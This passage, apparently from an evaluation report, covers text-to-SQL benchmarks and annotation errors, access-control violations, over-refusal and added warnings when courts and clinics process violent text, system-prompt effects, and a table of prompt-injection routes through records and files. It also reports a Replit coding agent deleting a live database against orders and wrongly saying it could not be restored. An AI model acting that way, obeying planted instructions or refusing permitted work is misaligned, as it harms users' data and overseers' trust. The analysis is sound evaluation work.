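This accepts any wording that leads to the right result, but it can also accept a wrong query. If every order had gone out in a single parcel, the faulty join would have returned $80 and passed.

The remedy is to run each query on several versions of the database and require the results to match on all of them. The table below adds a third query, a plausible but incorrect fix that uses `SUM(DISTINCT sales.amount)`, which adds each distinct amount only once.

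| Version of the database | Correct query | Faulty join | Join with `SUM(DISTINCT …)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's order goes out in one parcel | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Ben's order goes out in two parcels | $80 | $140 | $80 |
| As above, but Carla's order also costs $60 | $120 | $180 | $60 |

All three queries pass on the first version, and the bad repair still passes on the second. It fails only on the third, where two sales have the same amount.

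Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found a motor-racing database that stored lap times as text. In text order, "11:00" comes before "2:00", because 1 comes before 2. A query that sorted the times as text could still find the slowest lap if every lap took less than ten minutes. They added a driver with an 11-minute lap so that this query would fail.

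A grader can reject a correct query, and testing on extra versions of the database does not prevent this. Suppose the model returns the $80 total and the number of sales, 2. The manager would not mind the extra column, but the result does not match the reference. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes giving partial credit by counting cells. One of the two returned cells is in the reference result, so precision is 50%. The returned cells include the only cell in the reference, so recall is 100%.

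A correct query also fails if the reference is wrong. If the person who wrote the reference had used the faulty join, the reference answer would be $140 and the grader would mark $80 as an error.

### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Spider, released in 2018, tests whether a system can write queries for many different databases. Its databases are small and orderly, and models had largely mastered the test by 2024. BIRD, from 2023, was meant to be closer to real work. According to the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, BIRD contains 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 large databases, with messy values and notes on specialist terms. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. ChatGPT scored about 40% in March 2023, and the best system had reached 71.83% by July 2024.

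Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that by August 2026 the top score on the BIRD leaderboard was 82%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could score in the mid-80s. They also used examples that experts had checked to train a model past human-level accuracy.

Spider 2.0 is much harder than the original Spider. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page describes 632 tasks from business use, on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. Some queries are over 100 lines long. When Lei and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, their system based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

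Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions on the Snowflake database platform, gets the most attention of the versions. The top score on its leaderboard has reached 90.31%. A published research system, *ProSPy* (2026), scored 60.51% with Claude Opus 4.5, so the result depends heavily on the system built around the model. Scores may also depend on familiarity with the test, because XLANG Lab released the correct results for every question in December 2024. It did so to let developers grade their own systems, but they can also tune their systems to those results.

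*Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that each question originally had one reference query, but that many turned out to have several valid queries with different correct results. The maintainers have kept updating the grader, so old and new scores may not be directly comparable.

### What happened when experts checked the answers

Jin and colleagues audited the questions and references in two of these benchmarks. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 examined each example, running queries to test the reference against the data. Two of the researchers then independently checked everything the agent flagged, and the team looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases.

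They found errors in 263 of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%), a selection from BIRD's public development questions. They also found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public (62.8%). An earlier audit had put the rate for BIRD Mini-Dev at 32.3%.

The most common fault was misunderstanding the data, which affected about 58% of the faulty examples in each benchmark. Some references treated everyone who had edited a post as its owner. In four Spider 2.0-Snow examples, the query did not remove rows duplicated by an operation such as a join, as in the clinic's $140 total. Other examples got the subject matter wrong. One BIRD note defined "K-12", the American term for all of school education, as grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten, the "K" in the term.

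An error in an example does not always change its grade, because the audit also counted ambiguous questions and a flawed reference query can still return the right result. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took 100 random BIRD development questions, corrected 48 of them, and tested 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. It went from wrong to right on 12 questions where only the reference query had changed, and the old references for five of those questions had counted repeated rows.

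| System | Rank with original answers | Rank with corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The researchers also compared the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32.

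With only 16 systems, the 0.32 correlation is imprecise, and the underlying value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. Systems with similar scores also swap places easily when there are only 100 questions. GSR fell nine places even though its score improved slightly. The researchers revised the examples until they and the o3-based agent agreed, so the corrected answers may favour systems that interpret questions the way such models do. Still, CHESS's 19-point rise is hard to dismiss, and a buyer who had relied on the original ranking might have passed over one of the two best systems.

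Other work supports the main finding. When Alrashed and colleagues used their checkers to audit Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, they traced more than two-thirds of the supposed model failures to flawed references. Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings that give different answers. Accepting either reading raised four current models' accuracy on those questions from 25% to 57%. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference counts joined rows and gives 2,260, but most people asking that question would want each account counted once, which gives 55.

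These errors also make the top scores harder to interpret. If most references were wrong, a system could hardly score 90% on Spider 2.0-Snow unless it had learned to reproduce their mistakes or the maintainers had since corrected them. The maintainers did update the reference queries in October 2025, after the audit's copy was made. The human score on BIRD is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It comes from a hidden test set, which may be cleaner than the development questions, but it still measures agreement with the references, so a higher score does not show that a model answers a manager's questions better than a data engineer would.

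### Queries that reveal, change or overload

A query can answer the question correctly and still do harm, for example by showing a receptionist psychiatric diagnoses. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested whether models respect limits on data access. They gave each database a set of plausible job roles, each with a list of the columns it could read or change. The model received the question, the role and its permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. A *violation* is a query that uses forbidden data or answers a request the model should have refused.

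| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the model should refuse | 47% | 65% | 76% |
| Violations by GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Violations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Violations by Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The violation rates are shares of all requests, including permitted ones. Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model specialised in SQL, almost never refused a request. GPT-5 and Claude did far better, but they broke the rules more often on the harder databases. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

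About two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD were not leaks, because the queries used only permitted columns. The model should have refused these questions, since answering them required forbidden data. Instead, it wrote queries without that data, which would give the user a wrong answer.

This also explains why hiding the forbidden columns from the model can increase violations. When Fei and colleagues removed them from the schema, GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. Violations that returned the result the user had asked for became rarer, but those that returned something else more than doubled. Further training cut one small model's violations on Spider from about 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused a fifth of all requests.

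The main test covers columns and types of operation, not individual rows, so it does not show whether a model would restrict a doctor to her own patients' records, which are in the same columns as everyone else's. It also does not cover deduction from permitted data, such as working out a salary from an hourly wage and the hours worked.

Statements that change data get less testing. *BIRD-INTERACT* criticises earlier multi-turn benchmarks for often including only queries that read data. LiveSQLBench includes requests to change data, and Fei and colleagues describe one that went wrong. The user wanted to mark certain audits as overdue, which the role did not permit. The model noted in its reasoning that this required an update, but its final query only listed the audits. No data changed, but a user who saw the list might have thought the update had worked.

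The opposite mistake can do much more harm. The SQL command `DELETE FROM sales` removes every row in the table unless a condition limits it. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent was building software, but a text-to-SQL system whose database account can delete records carries the same risk.

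A query that only reads data can still overload the system. If the model leaves out the condition that links two tables, the database pairs every row of one with every row of the other. With 50,000 sales and 80,000 deliveries, that makes four billion rows, and other users may have to wait while the database processes them. BIRD has a separate score that rewards correct queries for running quickly, but it is an average over many questions, so it is little help in spotting the rare query that brings a clinic's system to a halt.

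The database itself can prevent most of this harm, whatever the model writes:

| Risk | Setting in the database | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading forbidden columns | Permission to read only named columns | The database rejects the query |
| Reading forbidden rows | A rule that filters rows for each user | The query sees only the permitted rows |
| Changing or deleting data | An account that can only read | Updates and deletions fail |
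| Overload | Limits on running time and memory | The database stops the query |

These settings work only if the assistant connects with the permissions of the person asking. If it uses one powerful account for everyone, the database gives a receptionist the same access as a doctor. The limits also have to apply to every query, including one that the model writes because of an instruction hidden in a stored record.

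Permissions can also cause silent errors, because a rule that filters rows usually produces no error message, unlike one that rejects the query. If such a rule hid Ben's sale from a receptionist, the correct query would return $20 instead of $80, with no sign that anything was missing. The clinic's software needs to show when a total covers only the records the user is allowed to see.

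## How do models treat harmful or hostile text in each task?

A database can reject a forbidden query whatever the model writes, but document tasks have no such barrier. In an invented example, a patient's record says, "Her partner strangled her twice last week and threatened to kill her." The doctor gets a full summary of that record only if the model does not refuse to write one.

| Response | What the doctor receives |
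|---|---|
| Faithful summary | "Partner strangled her twice last week and threatened to kill her." |
| Added warning | The same, after "Content warning: this record describes domestic violence." |
| Softening | "She reports recent conflict with her partner." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise descriptions of violence." |

The refusal is an over-refusal, but at least the doctor knows to open the record herself. Softening is more dangerous because nothing alerts her to the error. Strangulation can cause injuries that appear days later, and a doctor who reads the softened summary has no reason to look for them. The added warning takes her only a moment to read, but in a translated leaflet it would give the patient text that the clinic never wrote.

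A model can also be wrong to produce a faithful output. If the partner asked it to translate a threatening letter to the patient, an accurate translation would be harmful compliance.

How often a model refuses harmless prompts is a poor predictor of how often it complies with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but in individual models one rate can be much higher than the other. On one benchmark, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.3% of toxic ones, while a small DeepSeek model refused 0.3% and complied with 29.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, and Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both.

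### Asking for harm and handing it over

Most HELM Safety benchmarks put harmful requests to the model directly. These requests usually make their aim plain, and the model would have to supply the dangerous content itself. A translation request, by contrast, is ordinary, and the user already has the text. A model that has learned to recognise harmful requests may therefore not react to harmful material in the text it is asked to translate.

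Results from two studies suggest that models are more willing to process violent text than to answer direct requests about violence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models declined about 95% of direct requests about violent crimes. But in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues found that graphic violence was the kind of harmful text that models were most likely to process. The studies used different models and graders, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

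### Chu and colleagues: harmful text in everyday tasks

Chu and colleagues created their test texts by asking a model trained to comply with any request harmful questions in ten categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that flags harmful text, marked 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. Two people checked 400 of these and agreed that all were harmful. The researchers then combined each of the 1,357 harmful answers with nine everyday tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The same classifier graded the 12,213 outputs from each model.

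The table shows the share of outputs that the classifier flagged, averaged over the nine models. The last column gives a rating, from 1 to 5, of how closely the flagged outputs followed the user's text.

| Task | Harmful-response rate | Reliance on the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarisation | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explanation | 0.352 | 4.94 |
| Writing a story from the text | 0.325 | 4.75 |
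| Polishing | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extending the text | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Dissemination | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Writing in the text's style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Writing posts on the text's topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

Translation and summarisation had the highest average rates of flagged output, but these outputs added almost nothing to what the user had supplied. Rates differed widely between models. Qwen3 produced a flagged translation for 95.6% of the texts and Gemini 3 Pro for 61.4%. Llama 3 8B had the lowest overall rate across all nine tasks, at 4.3%.

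GPT-5.2 had a higher overall rate than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, 0.355 against 0.217. Most of the increase came from violence and threats. A violent text led to flagged output in an average of 7.3 of the nine tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 1.6 with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 was less permissive with sexual content, where the average fell from 3.7 to 2.8.

The differences between tasks may not reflect differences in the models' caution. A complete translation of a harmful text repeats all of it, while a summary drops much of the detail and a post about something else may keep hardly any, so the classifier would flag these outputs at different rates even if a model never refused anything. The sample instruction for translation also asks for traditional Chinese, so comparing translation with the English tasks assumes that the classifier works equally well in both languages. Its accuracy was about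 0.81 on 600 outputs that people had also labelled.

An output can go unflagged even though the model did not refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had passed as not harmful, all from small models. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Genuine refusals were much more common among larger models.

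Every text in the main test was harmful, so a model that refused all requests would get a perfect score. This is probably a larger limitation than the use of synthetic texts. When Chu and colleagues had a model rewrite 184 harmful posts from the message board 4chan, the tested models responded to the originals and the rewrites in much the same way.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers told six older models to check 94 hateful texts for harm before translating them. Harmful output fell below 5% for five models, and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models could evidently recognise much of the harmful text when told to look for it, just as coding models avoided more security flaws after a reminder. The experiment does not show how many legitimate documents they would have rejected after the same instruction.

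### The Swiss court: refusal as the error

At the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, clerks and judges use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal cases describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes add warnings or refuse to process them. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*.

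The researchers began with more than 15,000 public documents from the court's criminal division. They used a list of obscene, sexual and violent words to narrow these to 648 passages, which three model judges ranked by severity. They kept the 100 most severe, had a model translate them so that each was in German, French, Italian and English, and wrote 13 requests for every version. They ran the resulting 5,200 prompts three times on each of five open-weight models. Three other models judged the outputs by majority vote.

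| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma refused almost as rarely as Qwen3, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, and court staff would have to remove each one. GPT-OSS never added a warning and refused twice as many summaries as translations. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied one small Llama model and found that over-refusal had a different internal pattern in each of five tasks, whereas refusals of harmful requests shared one pattern across tasks.

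The judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals and fairly well on warnings, but Wuhrmann and colleagues did not check the judges' verdicts against human ones. Agreement on softening was only 0.05 for translations and 0.40 for summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers dropped it as a measure. Every summary leaves out detail, and it is hard to say in general when that becomes softening. A clinic could avoid that question by listing the facts each summary must contain, as it would to measure a coverage rate. If the list included "strangled", a summary that said only "conflict with her partner" would fail.

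These rates come from the hardest material and would be far too high for the court's ordinary work. Refusals are much rarer on everyday questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Language and chance

The models treated the court's passages differently depending on the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added warnings to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20.2% of those into Italian. The pattern differed between models, which Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute to uneven safety training across languages. Three of the four versions of each passage were machine translations, so some of the difference could come from machine translation making the wording harsher or milder.

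Varying the language of the instruction gave a cleaner comparison because the passage stayed the same. A clerk who wants a German ruling in French can write the request in either language. Writing it in the language of the ruling multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Language effects also varied by model in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), where putting one part of a prompt into Spanish changed refusal rates by 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points across four models.

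A clinic that tests a model only in English could therefore miss most of its refusals in Portuguese. Refusal rates in *HealMed* were low but still varied by language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall but 2.0% of those in Zulu.

Some of the variation was chance. When the researchers repeated each court prompt three times, the results over all five models were:

| Runs with a refusal or warning | Share of prompt–model pairs |
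|---|---|
| None | 81.1% |
| One | 8.2% |
| Two | 4.7% |
| All three | 6.0% |

A refusal or warning appeared at least once for 18.9% of the pairs, but about two-thirds of those produced one only some of the time. A single run would have shown a refusal or warning for about 12% of all pairs on average. The researchers estimate that random sampling accounts for 27% of the variation in whether a model refuses or adds a warning. A clerk who gets a refusal may therefore succeed by asking again, and a tester who tries each prompt once will wrongly record some prompts as never triggering a refusal.

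### Is a faithful translation a failure or a success?

Models can rank in opposite order on the two tests. Qwen3 had the second-highest harmful-response rate in Chu and colleagues' study but a perfect record on the court's prompts. Llama 3 was the most cautious model in Chu and colleagues' study, while Llama 3.3 was one of the two models that refused the court's prompts most often. The studies used different versions of both models, so this is only a rough comparison. But a reversal is to be expected when one test penalises faithful renderings of disturbing text and the other rewards them.

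Chu and colleagues argue that a conscientious person would stop working on a harmful text. They cite the code of ethics of an international translators' association, which by their account requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. They also mention a man convicted in the United States of supporting al-Qaeda, who had translated extremist books and videos, among other things. In their own example, translating a text about ways to bully people from English into French could spread the harm to French-speaking communities.

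The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, took nearly the opposite view. It told models to comply with requests to translate, summarise or otherwise transform sensitive text that users had supplied. The stated reason was that someone who already has the text gains little from a transformed copy, which many simpler tools could also produce. Models were not to add new harmful content, fill gaps or correct dangerous instructions.

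This argument is weaker for translation than for summarising, because a person who cannot read a text does not fully have its contents until it is translated. A refusal still achieves little, though, if the person can paste the text into an ordinary translation program.

The permission did not override OpenAI's rules on hate, extremism or self-harm, so even under this policy a model should have refused some of Chu and colleagues' texts. The results for GPT-5.2 roughly match these rules. Violent texts led to flagged output in most of the nine tasks, while hateful texts did so in an average of 1.4. Texts about self-harm and threats fit less well, averaging between 1.9 and 4.6 tasks. The study's moderation classifier scores only what a text contains, not whether a model was permitted to process it.

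The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, notes that an earlier version of the spec prohibited sexual content involving minors even when the user had supplied it. The Swiss researchers put 89 of their 100 passages in a category that combines sexual content with offences against minors, so some refusals by GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, might reflect a rule of this kind. Whether or not such a rule should cover a court's account of a crime, a refusal is an error for the court.

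Wuhrmann and colleagues defend the court's standard on the grounds that the staff using the output already hold the rulings, know the languages and handle such material every day. A warning can look like an attempt to influence how the staff see the case. The researchers also accept that refusals and warnings are expected for the same content outside criminal law. Chu and colleagues make the opposite concession, that a model would be refusing too much if it declined to explain what a discriminatory term means.

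The appropriate standard therefore depends on the use case. A doctor summarising an account of an assault and a court translating a judgment need faithful output. A public website that translates anything for anonymous visitors has more reason to decline threats or recruitment material. The clinic might need to apply both standards to one model, letting staff process records that the public chat on its website should not process.

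The argument that the user already has the content does not apply to the clinic's other two tasks, code generation and database queries. Someone who describes a malicious program does not yet have the program, and a receptionist who asks in English for psychiatric diagnoses does not yet have the list the query would return. OpenAI's rule also covered only information, so a model could not justify a prohibited action by calling it a translation. Turning "delete these records" into SQL and running it would be an action.

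### When a refusal takes the place of the text

Some refusals go to another program rather than to a person who could act on them. Suppose a website translates users' posts into English and passes them to a program that looks for abuse. If the model declines to translate an abusive post, the program receives the refusal message instead and may find nothing wrong. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, describes refusal as a key risk in such systems. Further training on translation lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B in every language tested, but it could make abuse detection less accurate in languages with little training data.

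Refusal messages can also distort research. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models asked to edit social media posts, some of them offensive, sometimes returned a refusal message instead. The researchers used another model to find these messages and then removed them. A clinic that sends model output straight to patients or to another program needs a similar check.

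Models also refuse more often when a text concerns certain groups. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the abuse while keeping the meaning. Depending on the model and the English dataset, between 2.7% and 32.5% of the responses were refusals or contained unwanted moralising. The researchers counted both as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was lower. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refused texts as among all the texts, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. A moderation service using such a model would give less help with abuse aimed at those groups.

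### Does it help to tell the model where it is working?

Wuhrmann and colleagues tried several system prompts (standing instructions that apply to every request) on 500 of the court's prompts. A single sentence telling Llama that it was an assistant at the court roughly halved its refusals. A longer version that explicitly permitted sensitive content mainly reduced warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. All the requests were legitimate, so the experiment could not show whether the model would also comply with more requests it should decline.

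Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones it refuses, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse anything. In this invented example, a stricter system prompt seems to make a model safer:

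| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Strict | 96% | 21% | 2.56 | −0.47 |

With the strict prompt, the model refuses more unsafe requests only because it refuses more requests of every kind. Its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones has not changed.

Across 13 models, after allowing for the other factors, the type of system prompt explained 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse but only 8% of the variation in the ability to distinguish requests, while differences between models explained more than 90% of each. Evidence for the newest proprietary models is thin, because the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. If a clinic tries to reduce refusals by adding a sentence about its work to the system prompt, it should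 still retest the model on requests the model ought to decline.

### Instructions hidden in the material

Text can also be hostile to the system that processes it. In *prompt injection*, someone places an instruction in a document, web page or database record, hoping that a model will obey it. The person using the model may never see the instruction.

| Task | Where the instruction might be | What happens if the model obeys it |
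|---|---|---|
| Summarising a record | A letter in the patient's file | The summary leaves out or adds something at the letter writer's wish |
| Translating a leaflet | The leaflet itself | The model acts on a sentence instead of translating it |
| Writing a dose calculator | A file or web page that a coding agent reads | The program does something the pharmacist never asked for |
| Querying the database | A note stored in a record | The model writes a query the manager never asked for |

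An altered summary or translation would be another silent error, while database permissions would still limit what an unwanted query could do.

The usual principle is to treat harmful or hostile text as data. In its first *Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, not orders (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). This is simplest to apply in translation. A discharge leaflet consists largely of instructions, such as "call the clinic if you feel dizzy", and the model should translate them all without following them. The principle is harder for a coding agent to apply because some instructions in a project's files are legitimate, such as a note on how to run the tests. The agent has to work out which ones the pharmacist would want it to follow.

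It is less clear how often models obey hidden instructions in each of the four tasks. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Wuhrmann and colleagues tested this. Gupta and Tanwisuth included 2,520 items about conflicting instructions, some involving untrusted sources, but designed their experiment to compare models and system prompts, not kinds of task. The clinic could measure this for its own four uses by adding harmless instructions to some test documents and records and counting how often the model follows them.

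## Does a good result on one task predict a good result on another?

When models differ widely in strength, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others. The evidence for this is much weaker among the few models that a buyer would seriously consider. Testing only the summaries, or looking up each model's overall rank, would save the clinic a lot of work, but a good result there wouldn't guarantee good results on the other tasks.

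### One score for everything

To measure how closely results on different benchmarks go together, researchers calculate a *general capability factor*. This is a single score per model that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. These invented results show how it works:

| Model | Summaries | Translation | Code | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 50 | 1.82 |
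| B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 1.28 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 30 | −1.28 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 10 | −1.82 |

The first step is to rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Model A's 80 for summaries becomes 1.34, because it is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean of 65. The second step is to find the weights that make the weighted totals vary as much as possible between models, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.61 for summaries and 0.56 each for translation and code, so A's general score is:

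0.61 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 0.45 = 1.82

Statisticians call this total the *first principal component*. Its variance over the four models is 2.47. The three rescaled columns each have a variance of 1, so the general score explains 2.47 / 3 = 82% of the variation. Model A has the highest general score but writes worse code than model B.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied a related method to HELM's results for 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, which together explained 82% of the variation. Scores on the two news-summary tasks were related to the comprehension factor and almost unrelated to the reasoning factor.

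*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across 77 models. The first three components together explained about 97%, and the third mostly reflected programming. The researchers could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of much weaker models on simple benchmarks.

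Newer studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that the main factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variation among 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of those benchmarks was 0.79.

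Zhu also tried to predict results on benchmarks left out of the general score. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step office tasks. For each of these four, a simple average of the other 11 explained about 77% of the variation in scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, though the average did better with some prediction methods.

These results are the best argument for a single score, but they are weak evidence about the clinic's tasks, because none of the 12 benchmarks is devoted to summarising, translating or database queries. Coding also seems partly separate from other abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding benchmark and a hard general-knowledge benchmark had a correlation of only 0.04, although that figure may come from as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis whose second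 component, called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

### Do safety benchmarks measure something else?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated what safety benchmarks measure. They used 12 capability benchmarks to calculate a general score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated these scores with the models' safety results. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models got safer scores.

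| Benchmark | What earns a safer score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Reading it correctly | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text does not | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
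| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability. A developer can improve its results on these just by training a more capable model, and Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. The gains may still be useful, since a clinic would want a model that avoids misconceptions, but the benchmark adds little to what the general score already showed. The negative correlations are more of a problem for a buyer who relies on the general score. The more capable models were more sycophantic, for example. (The WMDP result is almost true by definition, because the score falls as a model's knowledge grows.)

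Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) confirmed the overlap on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, were about as similar as rankings from benchmarks of the same capability. Summarisation was the exception, perhaps because it is a partly separate skill or because its scores are unreliable, as they were in HELM.

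Safety rankings were much less consistent. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, whether refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. BBQ accuracy correlated better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't include that information, so a model can fail through prejudice or careless reading. Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

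In the same study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This conflicts with the near-zero correlation that Al Hasan and Biswas found in 21 open-weight models. The two studies used different models and prompts, so a buyer can't assume that the trade-off does or doesn't exist.

Benchmarks can also agree because of how they are graded. Desai and colleagues found that a shared model judge predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. If the clinic used one judge for summaries and translations, some of the agreement between the results could come from that judge's biases.

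Safety benchmarks for agents can't replace one another either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but second to last on InjecAgent, which measures resistance to hidden instructions. On R-Judge, where the model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, it labelled only 4% of the safe records correctly, the lowest share of any model.

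A safety benchmark can seem to measure capability under one metric but not another. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records recognised correlated at only 0.16. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality as rated by users. A high general score is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely, even though it predicts results on many benchmarks described as safety tests.

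### The same 12 models on three tasks

Tamber and colleagues published error counts for the same twelve models on several tasks, which allows a direct comparison between tasks. The models summarised articles from two collections, answered questions about supplied passages, and wrote overviews of businesses from structured data. FaithJudge, an imperfect grader, counted the responses that contained unsupported statements or failed to do the task.

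| Model | FaithBench summaries (of 72) | RAGTruth summaries (of 150) | Questions (of 139) | Writing from data (of 150) |
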